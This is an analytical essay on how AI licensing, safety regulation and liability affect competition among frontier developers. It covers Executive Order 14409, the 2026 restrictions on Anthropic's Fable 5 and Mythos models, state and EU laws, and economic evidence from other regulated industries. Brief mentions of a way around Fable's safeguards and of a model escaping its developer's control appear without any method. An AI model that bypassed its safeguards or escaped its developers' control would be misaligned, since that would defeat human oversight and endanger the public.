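A compulsory license with a rate based on revenue would do the most to help commercial developers enter the market, because owners could not refuse to license and developers would not have to pay before they had revenue. García proposes a narrower version for the United States. An owner could keep an exclusive deal for about six months, after which any developer could use the material at a rate set by law. The rate would be deliberately unattractive to encourage owners to negotiate instead. But only an exclusive deal would trigger the license, so an owner could avoid it by also signing a deal with a second large developer or by licensing to nobody. It is therefore unclear whether García's proposal would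 have helped Ross.

Under collective licensing, one organization negotiates for many owners, which cuts the cost of bargaining for both sides. A group of web publishers and technologists has started one called Real Simple Licensing, which also lets a website state its terms in a form that software can read. A voluntary organization cannot license the works of people who never joined, but an extended collective license covers those works too unless their owners opt out. Large owners would probably opt out if they could earn more on their own. According to Stratton, publishers strongly oppose both extended collective licensing and compulsory licenses.

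With a levy, the government would tax AI revenue and spend the money on creative work, without tracing which works a model used. Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, favors looking at taxes and subsidies because individual license payments would be tiny. The image generator Stable Diffusion trained on more than 2 billion images, and its seller, Stability AI, was worth about $1 billion, so selling the whole company would have raised about 50 cents per image. Under a levy, developers would not have to find copyright owners, but owners would lose any say over how developers use their work, and Congress could spend the money on something else.

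Research exceptions help universities, libraries and nonprofits more than start-ups. EU law lets research organizations ignore copyright owners' opt-outs, but Public Knowledge reports that many projects cannot be sure they qualify, so they do not risk relying on the exception. A broad exception can also let companies avoid licensing by commercializing academic work. Academic researchers led the early development of Stable Diffusion before Stability AI commercialized it.

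An exemption for small firms is simple to administer if it depends on revenue, but a growing firm could face a large bill as soon as it passes the limit, as webcasters did. Legislators would have to decide what happens to a model that a firm trained while it was exempt. If the firm had to retrain it with licensed data, investors would factor in that cost from the start. If the firm could keep the model, a large company could wait for small firms to train models without licenses and then buy the firms. Charging each firm only on revenue above the limit would avoid the sudden bill, and applying the same charge to any buyer would make such purchases less attractive.

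## Which safety rules bind frontier developers today?

No American statute requires a developer to get government permission before releasing an AI model. State laws make the largest developers publish safety plans and report accidents, and European law also makes them test their models. Yet in June 2026 federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back, even though the government's review of new models was officially voluntary.

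### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models.

The review starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Because the decision depends on capability rather than compute or revenue, a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify, though it can ask. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days. It may also help officials choose "trusted partners" who will use the model early to better secure critical infrastructure.

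Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with its other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often described the period as a wait before public release.

Trump included a disclaimer in section 3(c) that the review does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this rules out an "FDA for AI," which would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. But it adds that the classified benchmark is just what such an agency would need. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the review could miss risks because developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too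 narrow, and 30 days may be too short.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company let only a few organizations use it. In the second week of June it released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the government's subsequent action as its most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

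On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that it had tested the safeguards before launch with the US and British governments, among others. The Commerce Department did not immediately comment, so this account of its reasons comes from Anthropic alone.

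Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, a source told CNN (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed but said the arrangement should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Hours later Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

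The Commerce Department lifted its limits on both Anthropic models on June 30, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The limits had lasted 18 days. OpenAI was cleared for a broad launch by July 8, twelve days after its limited launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

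### Is the review really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have a model. The think tank sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy."

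An article in the legal journal Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But when officials acted against Anthropic, they used export controls, which section 3(c) does not affect, rather than the executive order. A developer that skips the voluntary review therefore still risks later action by the Commerce Department. Industry executives have said that bypassing the review would be risky for this reason, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

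"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June, when two developers could not sell their newest models freely until officials agreed. Cooperation didn't reliably prevent this, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before it launched Fable. It is less clear whether the term still applies, because officials improvised the June process before the government had finished the framework meant to govern it.

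The critics mostly object to how the government used this power, not to the power itself. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress agrees that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants public disclosure and judicial review. It warns that without them, a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own. The center also notes that the administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate dispute involving the Defense Department.

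### A framework that few developers have read

The administration met its August 1 deadline for the AI framework. The White House then refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, the White House went over the document with leading AI companies.

The public knows about the framework only through people who spoke to reporters. According to Ramkumar, it covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and their makers are asked to submit them for testing before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Developers and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

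American open-weight models, including Nvidia's, are exempt from the White House review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States falls behind China. Open models were also less capable than the best closed ones. The exemption spares many smaller developers the review, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds if open models catch up. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours. If open models stay six or seven months behind in cybersecurity skills, as Epoch AI estimated in October, then by early 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with the abilities that worried officials in June 2026, and American developers could release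 such a model without review.

The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked it to do so in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed the framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

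Being left out does small developers little harm for now, because few of them make anything the framework covers. It would matter much more to a start-up building a closed model that might soon be good enough to qualify. Its founders could not tell investors which tests the model must pass or how long they might take, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could plan around both. Open-source developers are less affected, but they have to rely on press reports for evidence that they are exempt.

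The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know at that time, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating developers can still share models with foreign governments.

### The accord and the state laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary and do not let anyone block a release.

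California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual computer calculations. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and state officials cannot stop a release.

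California lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the aim is partly to gather evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

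### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer trained them. Every developer must write technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

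Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-weight developers can skip most of the documentation if their model poses no systemic risk.

### Three proposals in Congress

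Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original version would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

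Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the clearest case of release approval among the three, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A slow decision would keep the model off the market, whereas under a power to block, the developer could proceed until officials acted.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

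Senator Maria Cantwell has her own framework. Londono (2026) reviews it for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* and argues that a federal law helps only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that these thresholds mirror California's. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court,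 and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim objects that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as safe, and the outside evaluators would not need a license. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

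Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Anthropic's experience in June helps explain the draft. An official had cut off its newest models on a Friday evening with little explanation, and the draft would make officials produce evidence in court first. Start-ups would get the same protection as Anthropic, so this part of the bill doesn't raise rivals' costs. But a court might take weeks to act on a risk that, under the draft, must be imminent.

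### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status | Trigger and exemptions | Main duties | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 framework | In use, voluntary, unpublished | State-of-the-art hacking ability; US open-weight models exempt | Give the government early access | Nobody under the order; Commerce used export controls in June |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | The six signatories | Safety teams, outside auditors | Nobody |
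| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations; lighter duties below $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Similar to California | Similar to California | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines since August 2026 | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations; partial exemption for open models | Documentation, then testing, security and incident reports | European Commission may restrict or withdraw a model |
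| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed | Frontier models | Evaluations | Federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Advanced models | Approval before release | Federal government |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Admit government evaluators | Federal government |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated, under revision | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation, incident reports | Federal court, at Commerce's request |

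### How many firms each trigger catches

The White House framework probably catches three firms, and the accord binds six by name. For the laws based on compute, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens using about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just below Europe's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024), with 405 billion parameters, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens using nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well above Europe's threshold but below California's.

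If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. Many companies can afford the smaller run. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10²⁵ operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. They forecast that a law would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year if it instead applied to those trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest run so far.

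California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, all earn far more than that, so they face these duties if they have trained a large enough model. The same is true of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Z.ai's revenue in early 2025 was far below the limit. Because the test is based on revenue rather than spending, it also exempts from these duties a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing.

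### What compliance costs

There are few official estimates of what these rules cost a frontier developer. The Congressional Research Service gives none for the executive order and says it is unclear how the government will fund even its own new tasks. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. Those estimates were meant for products such as hiring software and were made before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models.

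As a rough estimate, a developer that hired 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each to write plans, run tests and file reports would spend $10 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of OpenAI's 2025 spending, and 2 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached California's limit. In the entry model, a charge five times as large removed only one of nine firms from the large market. The estimate leaves out any income a developer loses while it waits for a decision, as OpenAI did in June.

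Londono's worry about a patchwork of state laws is more serious for companies that face many unrelated rules. The California, New York and Illinois laws overlap so much that a developer can reuse most of its compliance work, though it must still track different reporting deadlines. Compliance costs would rise much faster if every state wrote its own tests.

Maximum fines differ more between California and Europe than the paperwork does. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial for a frontier developer. Europe's is 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent would have been about $390 million in 2025. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in revenue, and for one with €50 million it would be 30 percent of revenue. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, but a small developer above the compute threshold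 risks losing a much larger share of its revenue than OpenAI does.

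## Do approval requirements keep new firms out?

Regulation can require a firm to pay staff to write safety plans and run tests. The firm may also have to wait for a decision, guess what evidence an official will accept, or deal with officials who already know its rivals. Economists have studied how these burdens affected new and small firms in industries that governments regulated long before AI.

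### Drug approval and small firms

Since 1938, American companies have needed a safety review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. By the late 1950s the review took about seven months. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA more control over clinical trials.

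Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, compared the years before and after the change.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs launched | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that launched at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation, weighted by sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

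The four largest companies doubled their share of innovation while their share of total sales barely changed, so the shift was specific to new products.

New drugs might have become rarer anyway if researchers had already found the easy ones. Grabowski and Vernon therefore compared the United States with Britain, where companies drew on the same science under looser rules. The cost of producing a new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States, where they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled it. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also used Britain as a control and grouped American companies by research budget. Smaller companies suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity. The largest lost much less, and apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales. Rules that raise rivals' costs should have this effect whether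 or not the large companies wanted them.

Large multinationals could also earn money from a drug abroad, and learn how patients responded, while the FDA was still deciding whether to approve it. Of 57 American-discovered drugs that reached Britain in 1960–62, 38 had already gone on sale in the United States. In 1972–74, only 8 of 28 had. A company with no foreign operations had to find a partner or go without the foreign income.

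Small companies eventually recovered, although Congress kept the 1962 requirement. The health data company IQVIA counts 1,005 new drugs launched worldwide over 20 years and credits more than half to companies with under $200 million in research spending or up to $500 million in sales. In 2020, such companies both developed and launched 40 percent of new American drugs, according to Citeline's *More Small Biotechs Are Launching Drugs On Their Own*. Biotechnology had given them new ways to find drugs. Large companies would also buy a promising drug, or its maker, before the drug reached the market, so the small company didn't have to fund the most expensive stage of development. But the recovery took decades, and a start-up that sells itself to an incumbent does not become a lasting competitor, even if its drug reaches the market.

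### A charge on new cement plants

Cement is a better test of fixed costs because a 1990 regulation did not change how companies made it. That year, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for existing plants and additional environmental testing for new ones. The industry estimated the cost of that testing at $5 million to $10 million per plant.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, found 15 entries before the law and four after it in data from 1980 to 1999. Companies don't report what it costs them to enter, so Ryan inferred it by estimating how much a newcomer could have earned in each regional market, then calculating how expensive entry must have been to keep so many firms out. By this method, the average cost of entry rose 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million.

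That increase is at least four times the industry's estimate of the cost of testing. Delay and legal risk might explain the difference, but Ryan had no unregulated plants for comparison, so anything else that discouraged new plants in the 1990s might also explain it.

Ryan also simulated a market with two incumbents and two potential entrants over about 200 periods. All four firms were active in 132 periods under the old entry costs, but in only 78 under the new ones. An incumbent's long-run profit rose by about 6 percent. Ryan estimated the combined nationwide loss to buyers and producers at $810 million to $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air.

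### Waiting and guessing in medical devices

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device spends 34 percent longer in review than later entrants, or an extra 7.2 months. She estimated that this delay costs the company upward of 7 percent of the total cost of bringing the device to market.

The technology's novelty explained little of the difference in approval times. The main problem was that neither the company nor the FDA knew what evidence would be enough. After the FDA published guidelines for nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, according to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the Smith School of Business' report of a talk by Stern. Stern also said that the share of financially constrained firms was 25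 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among later ones. It seems that small firms can enter a regulated market but tend to wait for richer firms to enter first.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happens when the FDA relaxes its rules for medical devices. High-risk devices need clinical trials and an approval process that costs $75 million on average. For moderate-risk devices, a company has to show that its product resembles one already on sale, which costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of low-risk devices only have to register. The FDA has moved some device types, such as soft contact lenses, into a lower risk class, and Rogers compared them with similar types it did not move.

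After devices moved from the high-risk to the moderate-risk category, entry by companies with no previously approved device rose tenfold, while entry by experienced companies rose fourfold. After a move from moderate to low risk, entry by new companies rose 200 percent and entry by experienced ones did not change. The newcomers' stronger response suggests that the old rules had held them back more. Rogers attributes this partly to companies getting through review faster once they have done it before, and partly to small firms struggling to finance approval. Officials can favor incumbents without being captured by industry if incumbents submit better applications.

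Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths after the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices. But the FDA did this only for established devices with years of safety data, so the result is weak evidence about removing approval for a technology whose risks are still unknown.

### Customers who prefer established suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data but does not require official approval for products. It still helped large firms for a while, because their customers became more cautious. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising, video and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement began in May 2018, sites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were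 more likely to keep the big ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose 17 percent.

By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but in advertising, use of suppliers was still 6 percent lower and concentration 6.3 percent higher, as Johnson and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper. Regulators also criticized this category most. The rebound may mean that websites had overreacted, or that they stopped worrying because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The sector was also growing, which would have hidden any lasting loss.

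Rules can also make customers more willing to try an unfamiliar supplier. After the GDPR, websites' use of suppliers that help them comply with privacy rules more than doubled. Coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, are a more important example. American regulators require a large randomized trial, while European ones often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial. According to an article on the LSE's blog, American doctors had 11 stents to choose from and European doctors had 39, but the Europeans knew less about how well theirs worked.

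*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) estimated that the American policy came close to the best available trade-off and that Europe would gain from more testing. An earlier version of the paper concluded that without any information from testing, risk would shut the market down. Official tests can therefore reduce the number of entrants and still help those that pass, particularly a new company with no reputation.

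### What carries over to frontier AI

The cement result is hard to apply directly to frontier AI, where compliance is much cheaper relative to the cost of entry. For a developer spending $1 billion a year, a 22 percent increase would be $220 million, while the earlier estimate for compliance staff was about $10 million. Even a $220 million increase would only reduce the number of firms in the entry model from nine to eight. Cement incumbents also gained because the extra testing applied only to new plants, whereas an AI incumbent would need approval for every new model, several times a year, although it could keep selling its old models in the meantime.

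An approval process that doubled the cost of a model, as regulation did for drugs, would reduce the number of firms from nine to six. No current AI rule adds nearly that much cost, but a law might if it required something like clinical trials before each release.

Delay is a bigger threat in AI than in drugs or medical devices because models go out of date faster. Device pioneers waited an extra 7.2 months for approval, which is slightly longer than the best closed models' lead over open-weight ones in cybersecurity in October 2026. A developer held up that long could lose its whole lead. At Z.ai's early 2025 spending rate, the delay would also cost about $370 million, which few start-ups could raise with nothing new to sell. In June 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each waited less than three weeks.

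Stern's finding about guidelines probably applies best to frontier AI. While the White House framework stays secret, a newcomer has to guess what the tests require. The government could easily publish the procedure while keeping the test questions classified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have an advantage over a company with only one model, because they can use what they learn from each review to prepare for the next.

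There is less evidence so far that approval helps AI firms by increasing buyers' trust. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in one quarter of 2026 without an official certificate of safety. Hospitals and banks, which face rules of their own, might be more willing to try an unknown developer if a regulator had tested its model. Without such a test, they may stay with the largest suppliers, as websites did in 2018.

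### Just below a threshold

Most AI safety rules exempt small developers, so the cost of compliance falls on larger ones. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang used data on 1.2 million workplaces and descriptions of the work done in each occupation to calculate the share of wages that goes to regulatory tasks. That share was highest in companies with around 500 employees, where it was 47 percent higher than in the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than in the largest.

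In a summary for the Cato Institute, Michael Simkovic and his coauthors explain that small companies are exempt from many rules, while large ones can spread the work of specialists over more employees. Mid-sized companies no longer qualify for the exemptions but lack the scale of large ones. The average company spent only 1.3 to 3.3 percent of its wages on compliance, but this measure leaves out the work of learning the rules and getting to know the regulator, which falls mostly on newcomers.

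A company near a regulatory threshold has a reason to stop growing. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, an unusual number of companies stay just below that size, and those companies innovate less. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Suppose a developer earns a 10 percent profit on revenue of $490 million, and crossing the threshold costs it $10 million a year. It would then need revenue of $590 million to earn the same $49 million profit. If its revenue doubles every year, it would reach that level in about three months, and the threshold would have little effect on it. If it grows by 5 percent a year, it would need almost four years. Most companies the law covers are growing fast, since it applies only to those that have trained a very large model.

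Thresholds based on compute are easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run 10 percent above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations can shorten the run, probably with little loss of quality, because models improve slowly with extra compute. It could also improve its training data or let the model work longer on each question. The regulator would then miss a model that might be just as capable as one above the threshold.

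Europe's limit also burdens small developers more than California's does. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so $10 million of compliance would add about 70 percent. For a run at California's limit of 10²⁶, it would add 7 percent. A small developer would presumably hire fewer specialists, and the final run is only part of its spending, but the imbalance will grow as computing gets cheaper and companies with smaller budgets reach the European limit.

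### Building on another company's model

Most AI start-ups pay to use someone else's large model or adapt an open-weight one, rather than train their own. Safety rules for frontier developers mostly don't apply to these companies. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost far more than most start-ups can afford.

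Companies that build products on another firm's model depend on that firm's regulatory approval rather than their own. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive in June 2026, every business that had built a product on them lost access, though the directive was not aimed at those businesses. A start-up can reduce this risk by designing its product to work with several models, at some extra cost.

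Dependence on a supplier can also weaken safety. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a customer that would find it expensive to change suppliers. The customer has less reason to monitor its supplier, because it could do little about any problem it found, and the supplier responds by spending less on preventing harm. If approval rules left fewer suppliers, customers would have fewer alternatives and this problem would probably get worse.

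### The dispute over licensing AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. OpenAI said smaller companies and open-source projects should be exempt.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors made the fullest case for such a system in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement that might include requiring a license to deploy or even develop a frontier model. They acknowledged the risk of regulatory capture. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

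The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They said the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling so fast that a license could not keep such models out of the wrong hands for long, and would mainly strengthen a few companies. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere argued that regulators would struggle to define which models need a license, measure whether a model is safe, and hire people able to make these judgments.

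Others questioned the companies' motives. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI lab Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Time magazine had reported that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation.

OpenAI later changed its position. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous." A year later OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, but not as a lasting practice. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a barrier against newcomers, it gave up on one just as it was becoming better able to afford it. The change does not prove its earlier support was sincere either, because by 2025 the government was less interested in regulation, and approval would have slowed OpenAI's own releases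 while Chinese competitors kept releasing theirs.

Events have supported Anderljung and colleagues' warning about the danger more than their proposed remedy. Mythos had the kind of dangerous ability they warned about. California and Europe have since made reporting compulsory, but neither requires a license. Anderljung has continued to argue for oversight of frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain to oversee the most advanced development.

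Narayanan and Kapoor were right that capable models would spread, since anyone can now download one that is several months behind the leaders. But staying at the frontier has become more expensive, so a license could still control the newest models for those few months. Their warning about concentration remains untested, because the five companies that dominate the computing used for frontier AI reached that position without a licensing law.

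Guha and colleagues' doubts about regulators look partly justified, because officials explained so little when they restricted Anthropic's models. The government can now test a model's hacking ability, but most of the other harms people worry about are harder to test for. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal for rejected developers might even favor large developers less than the secret voluntary framework does.

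## Does liability favor large developers or small ones?

A developer can be sued when its model harms someone, even if it needs no one's approval to build the model. A court can't collect more than the developer has, so the same liability rule can cost a poor developer far less than a rich one.

### What a developer has to lose

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and its developer is strictly liable. A developer that can pay the full amount has an expected loss of $100 million a year. A developer with only $500 million in assets would go bankrupt, and its owners would lose that $500 million but keep their other property, so its expected loss is $5 million a year.

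Now suppose a precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve the risk. The rich developer takes it because it saves $50 million a year, but the poor one would save only $2.5 million and does not. The precaution is worth its cost only to a developer with at least $4 billion to lose.

The economist Steven Shavell put this problem in general terms, which Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, summarize. A firm spends an amount e on care, and the probability of an accident, p(e), falls as e rises. If an accident does damage D and the firm can pay for it, the firm chooses e to minimize

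e + p(e) × D

This is also the total cost to society, so the firm chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. But a firm with assets A, where A is less than D, minimizes

e + p(e) × A

The developer stops spending on care once another dollar would save it less than a dollar. If D is 20 times A, as in the example, that last dollar would still prevent about $20 of total harm.

A negligence rule narrows the gap between large and small developers. If courts regard the $20 million precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The precaution then eliminates the developer's expected liability instead of halving it, so it is worth taking for any developer with more than $2 billion to lose.

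Each total in the table is the cost of the precaution plus the developer's expected damages or insurance premium, assuming that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

| Rule | Developer that can pay $10 billion | Developer with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $70 million a year, takes the precaution | $5 million, does not |
| Negligence alone | $20 million, takes it | $5 million, does not |
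| Strict liability and compulsory insurance, with a discount for the precaution | $70 million, takes it | $70 million, takes it |
| The same without a discount, but rich developers may insure themselves | $70 million, takes it | $100 million, does not |

Strict liability alone gives a poorly funded developer an advantage of $65 million a year. The people it might injure bear the cost, since they would recover only $500 million of their $10 billion in losses. Compulsory insurance removes this advantage, and if insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it gives the well-funded developer an advantage of $30 million. A law that required proof of $10 billion in funds, with no option to insure, would shut out the poorly funded developer.

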